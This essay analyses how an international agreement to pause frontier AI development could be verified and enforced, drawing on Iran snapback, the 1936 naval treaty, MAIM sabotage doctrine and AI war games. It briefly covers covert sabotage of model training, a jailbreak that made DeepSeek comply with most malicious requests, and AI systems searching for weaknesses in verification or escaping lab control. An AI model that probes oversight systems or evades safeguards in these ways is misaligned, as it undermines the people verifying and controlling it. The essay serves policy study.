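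Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran returned to talks with the United States, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium. In September, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a way to resume inspections, but the three governments judged that it hadn't met their conditions. On 19 September, the Security Council failed to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay got only four votes, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

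The procedure worked as its drafters intended, but the sanctions came back six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in 2019. The process was automatic once started, but someone had to choose to start it. Because it restored all the sanctions at once, European governments held it in reserve while they tried to save the deal. They acted when they did partly because the right to use it was due to expire in October 2025. A mechanism that could restore a few sanctions at a time might have been easier to use earlier.

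Countries' acceptance of restored UN sanctions on Iran also depended on who triggered them. When the United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, nearly all the Security Council's members replied that it was no longer a participant. Russia and China also rejected the European move in 2025 and said they wouldn't treat the sanctions as valid. Iran announced that its new arrangement with the inspectors no longer applied. The penalty therefore made Iran's nuclear work harder to monitor when inspectors already couldn't account for its most highly enriched uranium.

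An AI agreement could adopt the reversed vote. If a neutral technical body documented a violation, the violator's compute limit would fall by a fixed amount after, say, ten days, unless both participants agreed to stop it. Neither side should be allowed to suspend inspectors' access in reply. A determined government could still expel the inspectors, but that would be a second and very visible violation.

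### Sabotage and strikes

If a violator ignores every penalty, the remaining options are force and a race. MIRI's draft treaty explicitly authorises force. Its article on "protective actions" would let any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues call this a last resort, to be used only after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council unless time is short. The attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and couldn't seek territory or a change of government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

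The draft argues that states would consider such attacks anyway, so stating the rules makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. That is reasonable, but the article is much looser than the other steps. Each government judges its own evidence, the review comes after the attack, and a forecast of what a rival "imminently intends" is enough to justify attacking. The promise not to retaliate would be very hard to keep if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

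Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain AI development with or without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeded. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The responses they describe start with espionage and rise to covert sabotage, such as using blackmailed insiders to corrupt a model or hackers to quietly degrade its training. Above that come open cyberattacks on cooling and power, then missile strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. Burying a data centre offers little protection, because it would take three to five times as long to build and insiders could still sabotage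 it.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The threat of sabotage could give a government a reason to admit inspectors. Hendrycks and his co-authors also consider a voluntary moratorium ineffective without verification and a threat of force, which is a fair criticism of an agreement that has neither.

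However, covert sabotage makes clear signalling difficult. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But an honest developer with a faulty cooling system may blame its rival, and a real attack may deter nobody because the victim mistakes it for a software bug. Participants that want their agreement to survive false alarms would do better to forbid covert sabotage among themselves and to announce any countermeasure they take.

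Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only while states can see into each other's projects and interfere with them. Both are probably easy while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security would also have to keep out criminals but let in foreign intelligence services. They rate the risk of war as high under such a standoff and low under a negotiated halt, though these ratings are judgements and they favour the halt.

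### Destroying both sides' data centres

Plan A proposes a way to destroy a rival's data centres quickly and without bloodshed. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. Forethought calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

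A cheater could prepare for the attack by disabling the shutdown mechanism and continually copying its models and methods to other sites. It could even fly in troops to defend the buildings. A third AI power would add to the difficulty. If China could reach only some of Europe's data centres and the United States only the others, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute.

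Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here that fear would protect the cheater. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China could avoid those losses by joining the race instead. An attack would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent a quick rebuild, and by then those might make up most of the physical economy. The plan would let each country keep some older chips in storage, and most of those would be American. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

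Gan's payoffs can show what would make the threat believable. Suppose, generously, that destroying both sides' data centres ended the danger and left each country with the 2.5 it gets from cooperation, minus the economic damage. A race is worth 1.0, so China would choose destruction if it valued the damage at less than 1.5, on a scale where national survival is worth 1. If Chinese leaders thought a race carried a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, the race would be worth 1.6 and the limit would fall to 0.9. The threat therefore depends, as Forethought argues, on leaders continuing to believe that a race is extremely dangerous, and a new president might not share that belief.

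The objection is a strong argument against relying on Plan A as a final guarantee, but a weaker argument that the threat has no value, because a would-be cheater can't be sure how a frightened rival will react. If the cheater expects the rival to hesitate, though, even a few days' delay could be enough for a very fast takeoff.

### Taking the decision away from people

Forethought suggests that, as compute accumulates, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation that makes the threat doubtful.

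It would also remove the last chance to notice a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Suppose each country's automated system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false detection each day. Over a five-year pause, there would be a 31% chance that at least one of them bombed the other side's data centres by mistake. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a false detection rate of about 1 in 360,000 days. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing, because real violations would be rare and cheaters would invent new kinds.

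People could also cause a false detection on purpose. An outsider that wanted both countries' data centres destroyed would only have to deceive one system, because the second might treat the first one's attack as the start of a war. The systems would also be advanced AI with control over weapons, even though the agreement's members doubt that they can control advanced AI. Giving AI this control would contradict both governments' public statements, since Xi wants AI always under human control and Bessent wants human judgement in command.

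Governments could automate only the reversible part of their response. When a system detected a violation, it would withhold the messages that keep the suspect's chips running, for perhaps 48 hours, while people examined the evidence and decided whether to respond more harshly. A false alarm would then interrupt computing for two days, which is serious when hospitals and banks depend on it but far less serious than an air strike. Customer services could run on separate chips that the system didn't control. If a cheater had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, its chips would keep running after the messages stopped, and inspectors could treat that as a confirmed violation.

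## Advances by outsiders and open-weight releases

None of these countermeasures applies to a developer that never signed. Suppose inspectors clear both A and B, and it turns out that C, a company outside the agreement, made the advance. C has broken no commitment, so A and B can't demand to inspect its data centre, and it has no agreed compute limit for them to cut. Yet both now have less reason to hold back, because they were partly trying to keep a dangerous ability out of the world, and C may be about to sell it or give it away.

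Each side might use C as an excuse to pull ahead of the other. Naval negotiators wrote rules for this situation ninety years ago.

### The London Naval Treaty of 1936

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit the size of their warships, but not the number. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. Japan had left the conference in January and Italy wouldn't sign, so the three countries included two clauses to deal with what countries outside the agreement might do.

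One provision was automatic. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any power from the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept a 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan declined on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), the record of the British Parliament, and the limit rose without anyone having to prove anything about Japanese ships.

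The other, Article 25, became known as the escalator clause. If a non-member authorised, built or bought a ship beyond the limits, any member could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. That member first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The members would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, all of them were free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

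A US State Department telegram shows that naval attachés in Tokyo expected Japanese battleships of up to 50,000 tons before Japan gave its answer on guns. In February 1938 the three governments told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it showed that what the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, called "persistent and cumulative reports" were unfounded (Hansard, 1938). Japan refused a week later.

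The members still had no proof that Japan was building forbidden ships. Johnson, the American chargé in London, reported that France hadn't been able to establish this with certainty. On 8 March the US secretary of state, Hull (1938), cabled that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. He would have preferred to use a different article, on changes of circumstances, which didn't require one. Read literally, however, that article let members change only their yearly building programmes.

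In the end they treated Japan's refusal as evidence. Britain said in its note, summarised in Papers Past's *Naval Force*, that it had no alternative but to regard the reports as substantially correct. This reasoning was weak because an innocent Japan might well have refused too, since Japanese naval circles argued that a weaker navy needs secrecy. If an innocent outsider would refuse nine times in ten and a guilty one always would, a refusal raises a 50% chance of guilt only to 53%. A participant's refusal is stronger evidence, because the participant has promised to answer.

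The conclusion was still correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937 and began a sister ship the following March. Their designers planned for about 64,000 tons and 18-inch guns, so the rumour of 43,000-ton ships that had reached Parliament understated their size. In July 1945, after American aircraft had sunk the *Yamato*, American naval intelligence still believed it had carried 16-inch guns.

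Britain and the United States gave notice around the beginning of April. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that. Hull wanted no upper limit. By May, largely because of British arguments, he would accept a limit of 45,000 tons, but he was ready to have none if the others wouldn't go that high. Hansard records that on 30 June the three countries signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Britain had wanted a lower figure and announced that it would stay within 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed similar terms with Britain that day. Italy, until then an outsider, joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

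Whether this saved the treaty or made it pointless depends on what the treaty was for. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, argues that the naval agreements of the later 1930s did not change what their signatories did, because they forbade only what the signatories wouldn't or couldn't do anyway. The new ceiling fits that description, since Hull had arrived at 45,000 tons by studying America's own needs. But the members kept a size limit when they could have abandoned it, and they kept their duty to tell one another what they were building. Britain and America also didn't race each other, and Hall gives the negotiations some credit for the close working relationship between the two navies. The clause did little to limit battleships, but it let the members respond to an outsider without falling out. Britain suspended the treaty when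 war began in September 1939, so we don't know how long the new ceiling would have lasted.

Permission to exceed a limit also helped only the members that could use it. When the gun limit rose, Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new battleships because a redesign would have delayed them by 18 months. The United States had designed its *North Carolina* class to take bigger guns, and fitted 16-inch ones.

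Japan needed four years to finish the battleship *Yamato*, so its rivals lost little by spending three months on talks. A developer outside an AI agreement could train and release a stronger model in those three months.

### What a published model reveals

If C releases an open-weight model, A and B can download it and start testing it the same day, whereas the treaty's members couldn't inspect a Japanese shipyard.

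The US government has done this with Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models, one of them about six weeks old. The best American model in the comparison solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. Another result helped correct the alarm that January over how cheap R1 appeared to be: one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but anyone who doubts its results can download the same models and repeat the tests.

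A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. When CAISI's testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested.

A test can confirm that C's model is able to write a working exploit, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't, because somebody with better tools or further training may get it to succeed next month. The released files show how large the model is but not how much data C trained it on, so nobody can work out the training compute from them. People could discuss the cost of DeepSeek's V3 only because DeepSeek published a figure. The files also can't show whether C has a stronger model that it hasn't released. On the scale of evidence set out earlier, a claim about a published model's abilities can go from rumour to confirmed within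 days, while a claim about C's methods or its next model may remain a rumour.

The same gap affects estimates of the American lead. Finke's figure of about seven months between American and Chinese models comes from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the lead had varied between four and 14 months since 2023. For open-weight models, Epoch estimated a lag of about a year in late 2024 and, using a different method, about three months in October 2025. These comparisons cover released models, but Anthropic held Mythos back and a Chinese company could do the same, so the true lead may be longer or shorter than the public one.

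C can't recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies. The model stays in circulation even if C joins the agreement the next day, and every other outsider can build on it. Participants have also helped outsiders by publishing research and releasing models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors, in 2017. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit in their draft treaty.

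### How large a margin to keep

A and B could advance together, just fast enough to stay a fixed distance ahead of the best outsider. This slows them only if that distance is smaller than their current lead.

Gan's model shows why. Suppose C is seven months behind and gets 80% of its progress from the leaders, close to Gan's figure for China. C's own research moves it forward at 20% of the leaders' present pace. The rest comes from learning, which speeds up or slows down in proportion to the gap. With a margin of M months, C's pace as a share of the present one is therefore

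0.2 + 0.8 × M/7.

A and B have to match that pace to keep the margin. If they insist on the full seven months, the result is 1.0, the same as in the race they already have.

| Margin over the outsider | Pace of A, B and C | Pace if C learns half as easily |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 100% of today's | 60% |
| 3.5 months | 60% | 40% |
| 2 months | 43% | 31% |
| 1 month | 31% | 26% |

To reach the 3.5-month margin, A and B would stop for about four and a half months while C closed half the gap, then continue at 60% of their old pace. A nervous government may find the pause harder to accept than the slower pace afterwards, because it would be deliberately letting its lead shrink.

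The numbers depend on a guess about where C's progress comes from, and they hold C's own research speed constant although its compute may grow. If C learned nothing from the leaders, its pace wouldn't depend on the margin, and A and B would have to keep racing to preserve any lead. The rule works better the more C depends on A and B, and the further C is behind them. The effect of distance is one reason to bring China into the agreement, since the next developer after China is much further back.

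### Adjusting the limit automatically

Somebody still has to decide when C has advanced. Article 25 let each member judge how far to depart from the treaty's limits, and the American government asked that there be no ceiling at all. The automatic gun clause allowed less argument because it specified the event, the date and the new limit in advance.

An AI agreement could copy the gun clause for open-weight models. If a neutral technical body found that a published model passed an agreed set of tests, the limit would rise for every participant by an amount fixed beforehand. A wouldn't need to suspect B of planning to exploit the news, because both would receive the same permission at the same time. Nobody outside C can test an unreleased model, so in that case the participants would have to rely on consultation.

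Somebody could exploit the adjustment by triggering it on purpose. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to try to meet any condition that relaxes the limits, whatever its purpose. A could pass a training method to C, wait for C to publish a model, and then receive a higher limit. The agreement could deny the increase to a participant caught doing this, but a deliberate transfer would be hard to prove because methods also spread through leaks and employees changing jobs.

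An automatic rule also lets the least careful developer set the pace for everyone else. The increase should therefore cover only the abilities the outsider has demonstrated. If C publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws, A and B may need comparable models to fix those flaws, but they don't need permission to automate AI research.

### Getting the outsider to join, or slowing it down

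Before Japan answered on guns, Britain planned to ask it not to force the other powers to use the escalator clause and bring down the whole treaty system, according to another US State Department telegram. The appeal failed, but in early 1938 the Japanese ambassador in London asked on his own initiative what assurances would satisfy the three powers. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to state its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and to say that it had no ships beyond the limits and no present intention of building any. Johnson reported that the Foreign Office was willing to give Japan similar information and keep the figures unpublished, but nothing came of it.

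Hall writes that joining the naval treaty would have given Japan only advance notice of what the others were building, and Japan valued its own secrecy more. A lagging AI developer could easily feel the same way. Italy joined as a condition of a wider friendship pact with Britain, which suggests that participants may have to offer something outside the subject of the agreement.

Scher and colleagues would offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if that failed. Access to good models could strongly attract a country that wants AI in its hospitals and factories more than it wants an AI company. Access would also give C's engineers more output from A and B's models to learn from, so A and B would have to watch for C using it as training data.

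Controls on chips can slow C without its consent. Scher and colleagues propose restricting exports of both chips and chip-making equipment, which would be much more effective if the United States and China both enforced the restrictions. If China were the outsider, it could respond by making more of its own chips. Like sanctions on a cheater, the controls don't affect existing chips, and they can't stop anyone from running a model that is already public.

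### Should participants publish their research?

If C learns mostly from A and B, they can slow it by sharing less. Under the simple version of Gan's formula, an outsider seven months behind would reach A and B's frozen level in about 14 months, or 19 if it learned half as easily.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Under what it calls total research transparency, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and anyone may run the same experiments. Model parameters and customer data stay protected, even from the researchers. If some participants dislike what another is doing, they talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it.

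Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, explains what outside scientists would gain from open research. When METR prepared its report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, every question it asked the companies had to be obviously connected to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the answers, because the companies hadn't finished deciding what to redact. With open research, scientists wouldn't have to know in advance which facts would matter, and researchers at rival companies could point out a violation as it happened. The engineer's story would also cause less trouble between A and B, because each could see the other's work.

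But C could also see whatever was disclosed. Planned Obsolescence accepts that transparency would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and much of America's lead over China, and expects governments will probably have to settle for something more limited. A ban agreed after publication would also bind A and B only after C had read the method.

Some critics of Plan A want to restrict dangerous methods to researchers with security clearances and impose criminal penalties for disclosing them. American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories, so each country could still check the other. Governments have long restricted technical knowledge about military radar and nuclear weapons, so such controls are at least possible. The AI Futures Project's side replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and companies' safety claims.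 Someone would also have to decide that a method was dangerous before most people qualified to judge it had seen it.

The better choice depends on how many chips lie outside the agreement. If monitors watch nearly every large cluster, as Plan A intends, publication gives outsiders ideas they mostly can't use at scale, and the gain in trust is probably worth it. If a capable developer remains outside the agreement, A and B should publish their safety findings and records of chip use, but let a joint team review new training methods before release. The review would have to be discreet, because even announcing that a method was too dangerous to publish could start a search for it, much as the Navier–Stokes rumour prompted OpenAI to start work.

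### If a new method makes compute limits ineffective

Secrecy matters most for a method that needs very little compute. California's threshold for a frontier model is a training run of 10^26 operations. If someone found a way to get the same result with a hundredth of the compute, 1,000 H100 chips could do it in about 29 days. At the 2025 prices in MIRI's draft, those chips would cost around $31 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. With a 10,000-fold saving, the 16 chips that the draft allows anyone to keep unmonitored could do it in 18 days.

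Defenders of Plan A doubt that this will happen soon, because most improvements in algorithms (about 90%, by one defender's estimate) have depended on large amounts of compute. This suggests that methods that need little compute will be rare, but a single one could be enough.

If C published such a method, lowering the compute cap wouldn't help for long, because inspectors would soon have to find machines as small as an office server. Keeping the old cap would restrain only those who chose to comply. A and B could still limit how many copies of a model anyone runs, since a million copies need far more chips than one. They would also need permission to use stronger models for defence, such as fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. The agreement should authorise these changes in advance and keep inspectors in place, so that the failure of one limit doesn't release the participants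 from the others.

If A or B found the method and both governments kept it secret, outsiders would take longer to get it. But each government could then run it on a few chips without the other noticing. Inspections designed to find data centres would give neither much assurance. The agreement would hold only if each government believed using the method was too dangerous even for the side that used it first.

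## One procedure applied to four breakthrough reports

Suppose A and B had put all these features into their agreement before the engineer talked to her friend. The procedure below is an invented example that combines them. No company or government has adopted it, and its deadlines are round numbers.

| Step | Complete by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Day 1 | A asks B in writing whether it is within the limits. B has two days to answer. |
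| Inspection | Day 15 | Inspectors visit the suspected site. For a rumour, A uses one of its six routine visits a year. With better evidence, it can demand a challenge inspection. |
| Consultation | Day 45 | For 30 days both sides keep to the limits and talk, while the neutral technical body grades the evidence. |
| Response | Day 45 | A takes the countermeasure that the evidence justifies, or invokes the breakthrough exception if the body doesn't override it. |
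| Restart | Day 75 | If A has decided on a full restart, it needs 30 more days to get its idle data centre training again. |

### What the steps cost in time

A full restart comes 75 days, or about 2.5 months, after the report. Gan's main example requires a response window of 6.89 months, so B's catch-up time would have to be at least 9.4 months. Catch-up time falls from 10.25 months at month 6 of the pause to 8.61 at month 12, and linear interpolation puts it at 9.4 at about month 9. The agreement would therefore last half as long as it would if A could respond at once.

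A and B can save time by starting the talks on day 1 and inspecting the site while they talk. If A also prepares its data centre during the talks, it can restart after about a month. If it waits for the inspectors' findings on day 15 before preparing, it can restart after a month and a half.

| Arrangement | Delay | Agreement holds until, in the main example | Between equals, if a 12-month lead is decisive |
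|---|---|---|---|
| Steps one after another | 2.5 months | Month 9 | Month 6 |
| Talks from day 1, preparation after the inspection | 1.5 months | Month 13 | Month 8 |
| Talks and preparation from day 1 | 1 month | Month 15 | Month 10 |

The last column shows the window that Gan's formula gives two equally advanced rivals, minus the delay. If a nine-month lead were decisive, an agreement with the slowest arrangement couldn't begin, and one with the fastest would last about three months.

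Cheaper monitoring helps more than rearranging the steps. In the main example, even the slowest arrangement would work until about month 23 if monitoring cost half as much.

### An anonymous leak about a participant

On day 0 an anonymous account posts that B is training a forbidden model at one of its declared data centres. Anyone could have planted the post, so A raises its estimate only from 5% to 7%. On day 1 A asks B whether any run above the limit is under way. B says no on day 3, and by then several newspapers have repeated the post, but neither the denial nor the coverage gives A any new information.

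Inspectors arrive on day 8 for a routine visit. They count the chips, compare the job records with the site's electricity use and find nothing wrong. If they would have caught a real violation 70% of the time, A's estimate falls to about 2%. A closes the matter without using its idle data centre.

Nearly all of the drop in A's estimate here comes from the routine visit. The visit would lower the estimate much less if the post described a site that B had never declared. If inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding the evidence, A's estimate would still be about 6% after they found nothing. Someone who wanted to wreck the agreement could also post a new leak every month, and A would run out of visits by the middle of the year.

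The procedure also can't determine whether a leaked claim that B's models are speeding up its research is true. METR's attempt to answer that question at Anthropic took slightly longer than the procedure's full 75 days and still left a wide range of possible answers. Evaluators who already worked inside B might have a useful answer by day 15, but new inspectors wouldn't.

### An outsider's strong open-weight model

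C publishes a model that finds software flaws better than anything A or B is allowed to train. On day 1, A and B tell each other that they have downloaded it and that neither is restarting. They skip the inspection step because they have no right to inspect C. The neutral technical body runs its agreed tests and confirms the model's abilities on day 5. An automatic clause then raises the limit for both A and B, but only for models that find and fix software flaws.

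If this permission had to wait for the consultation to end, attackers could use C's model for 45 days before defenders had anything comparable. The automatic clause should therefore take effect as soon as the tests are complete. A and B can spend the rest of the month discussing what they could offer C to join and what the tests can't show, such as whether C has a stronger unreleased model.

The procedure helps much less if C's model is good at AI research. Permission to fix software flaws doesn't protect A and B from being overtaken. They could agree to advance together and keep a small lead over C, but either could block that. A might also suspect that B gave C the method. By day 45 the neutral body would have confirmed what the model can do, but it might have only rumours about how C built it.

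### A participant's advance within the rules

The agreement caps compute, and B finds a training method that needs only a quarter as much. A hears a rumour of this on day 0. On day 3 B truthfully answers that it is within the cap, and on day 12 inspectors confirm this from its chip records. A now knows that B has kept its promise and may be far ahead.

The ladder of countermeasures doesn't help A, because B hasn't violated anything. Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an observable obligation, but it can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology and relative power change.

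The two sides have to resolve this case through consultation. Cutting both caps to a quarter would return B to roughly its old ceiling, but A doesn't have the method and would fall well below its own. If B shared the method and both caps then fell to a quarter, the two would be level again, with models no more dangerous than before. B would lose its advantage, so it probably won't volunteer to do this.

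A has some leverage over B if the breakthrough exception covers lawful advances. On day 45 the neutral body could confirm that B had made one, and A's cap would rise fourfold until B shared the method. A could then roughly match B by using more chips. Both would have more dangerous models than they had planned, but B would gain little by refusing to share.

This depends on measuring B's advance correctly. B could train a small model at a trusted site, where inspectors would see only the result and the chip-hours used. But B would have a reason to make the test go badly, and a method that saves little compute on a small model may save much more on a large one. Inspectors could estimate the advance more accurately by studying the method, but B would then have given away what the talks are about.

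### Solid evidence of a secret training run

In month 6 of the pause, B starts training forbidden models in an undeclared data centre. Eight months later, one of B's engineers gives A photographs and chip records, which match the site's electricity use. A sends its question and its demand for a challenge inspection in the same message, because a question alone would give B more time to hide things. Inspectors get in on day 6 and count 40,000 chips, and the violation is confirmed by day 8.

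B started in month 6 and needs 10.25 months to reach A's frozen level. If A works through every step in order, it restarts after about 10.5 months, roughly a week after B has passed it. If A prepares from day 1, it restarts after nine months, more than a month before B would catch up.

A relies mainly on the engineer, the inspection and the early preparation. The agreement should also let A end the consultation early once inspectors have confirmed a violation this serious. If the evidence had arrived after two months instead of eight, A could have tried a limited matching advance first. Now only a full restart is likely to preserve A's lead, though A can still offer to stop if B lets inspectors shut the site and accepts a lower compute limit.

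B could copy the model abroad before day 6, and B's engineers would remember how they made it. The procedure also does nothing until evidence arrives, and with the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's model, the evidence would usually arrive too late.

### How the parts interfere with one another

Preparing from day 1 rescues A in the last case, but it would be harmful in most of the others. In the earlier example, a source like the engineer raises 230 alarms in 1,000 situations, and 40 of the alarms are true. If A prepares after every alarm, it prepares unnecessarily 190 times, and B could mistake any of these preparations for the start of a race. If A waits for inspectors who catch 70% of real breakthroughs and never raise a false alarm, it prepares only 28 times. But it doesn't prepare for the other 12 real breakthroughs, and in the main example the extra two weeks' delay shortens the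 agreement by about two months.

A sensible compromise is to base A's response on the strength of its evidence. A would wait for the inspectors if it had only a rumour, but could begin announced preparations on day 1 if it had documents that the other side's experts could check. This rule would have kept the data centre idle after the anonymous post and still let A restart in time after the secret training run.

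Inspections can also shorten the time they are meant to protect. Gan calculates that when a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, slowing its learning from the leader by 10% adds about 0.6 months to its catch-up time. A visit that helped B learn 10% faster would take roughly that much time away from A, about as much as A loses by waiting for the inspectors before it prepares.

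After a rumour, inspectors should therefore have only the managed access described earlier, unless the participants have agreed to discuss a lawful advance.

### If the window is only days

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make a takeoff six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds when compute increases, the 100-fold growth that Forethought expects by 2033 would shorten a one-year takeoff to about ten days, with a range of six days to a month.

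A would get B's reply on day 3, but if the inspectors used their full two weeks, the takeoff would probably be over before they reported. Only measures that were in place before the rumour could help. These include evaluators inside each company, slow connections between groups of chips, and a system that automatically withholds the messages B's chips need to keep running. Forethought also suggests giving AI systems everywhere safeguards against searching for weaknesses in the verification system, and barring countries from keeping troops near their own data centres, where they could defend a cheater from attack.

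These measures would help with some of the four reports. An evaluator at B's declared site could check the anonymous leak within hours. The neutral body could test C's model in about five days, but that would take up half the window. B's advance within the rules wouldn't trigger any of the measures, so participants facing such short windows would need to limit capability as well as compute. The messages wouldn't help with an undeclared data centre either, and A could only attack it or join the race.

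Fast triggers make more mistakes because nobody checks the evidence first. If A and B each had an automatic system that wrongly detected a violation on one day in 1,000, the first false alarm would come after about 16 months on average. The agreement could probably survive a false alarm that only stopped some chips for two days, but perhaps not one that restarted the other side's research.

### What war games have tested

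Nobody appears to have tested a procedure like this one in a published exercise, but several exercises have covered parts of the problem.

The most relevant is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which two teams act as governments and two as technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Teams choose their actions simultaneously and can keep some secret. In the few games that produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources chose to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification, but they rarely prioritized audits.

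Players also negotiated late in the race, when time pressure usually kept them from finding terms that satisfied both states. Hasty agreements often led to cheating and then to cyber or military conflict. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. These results are a reason to settle the procedure before any breakthrough report arrives.

The game results are weak evidence about how often real governments would cheat. The three facilitators helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules rewarded teams for winning, and players knew the game would end within hours, so they had little reason to fear losing future cooperation. The results may be a better guide to a race in which everyone expects one lead to be decisive.

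*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, used to test how people react to such news. Participants, who were advising the US president, first heard from US intelligence that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI already and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true and how much time they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Some who worried more about safety were willing to give up part of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

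A consultation period is therefore most likely to fail with the people who most fear losing, even if everyone receives the same report. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes another exercise, about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. This supports having inspectors establish who made an advance before anyone chooses a countermeasure.

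In an April 2025 exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, gave participants ambiguous intelligence about an AI laboratory that might have lost control of its system, and later showed them signs that China might have achieved AGI. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant as saying that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also thought it seemed impossible to write a manual that covered every threat. The four cases above support his second point, since each needs a different part of the procedure and no single part works in all of them.

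RAND's exercises would be a practical way to test the procedure. Girven writes that each lasts two hours and that RAND has run 52 sessions across nine scenarios. Researchers could start with a restraint agreement already in force and give every group the same anonymous leak. Half the groups would have the procedure as well as the agreement, and the rest would have only the agreement. The researchers could then count how many groups in each half abandoned the limits before the inspectors reported.
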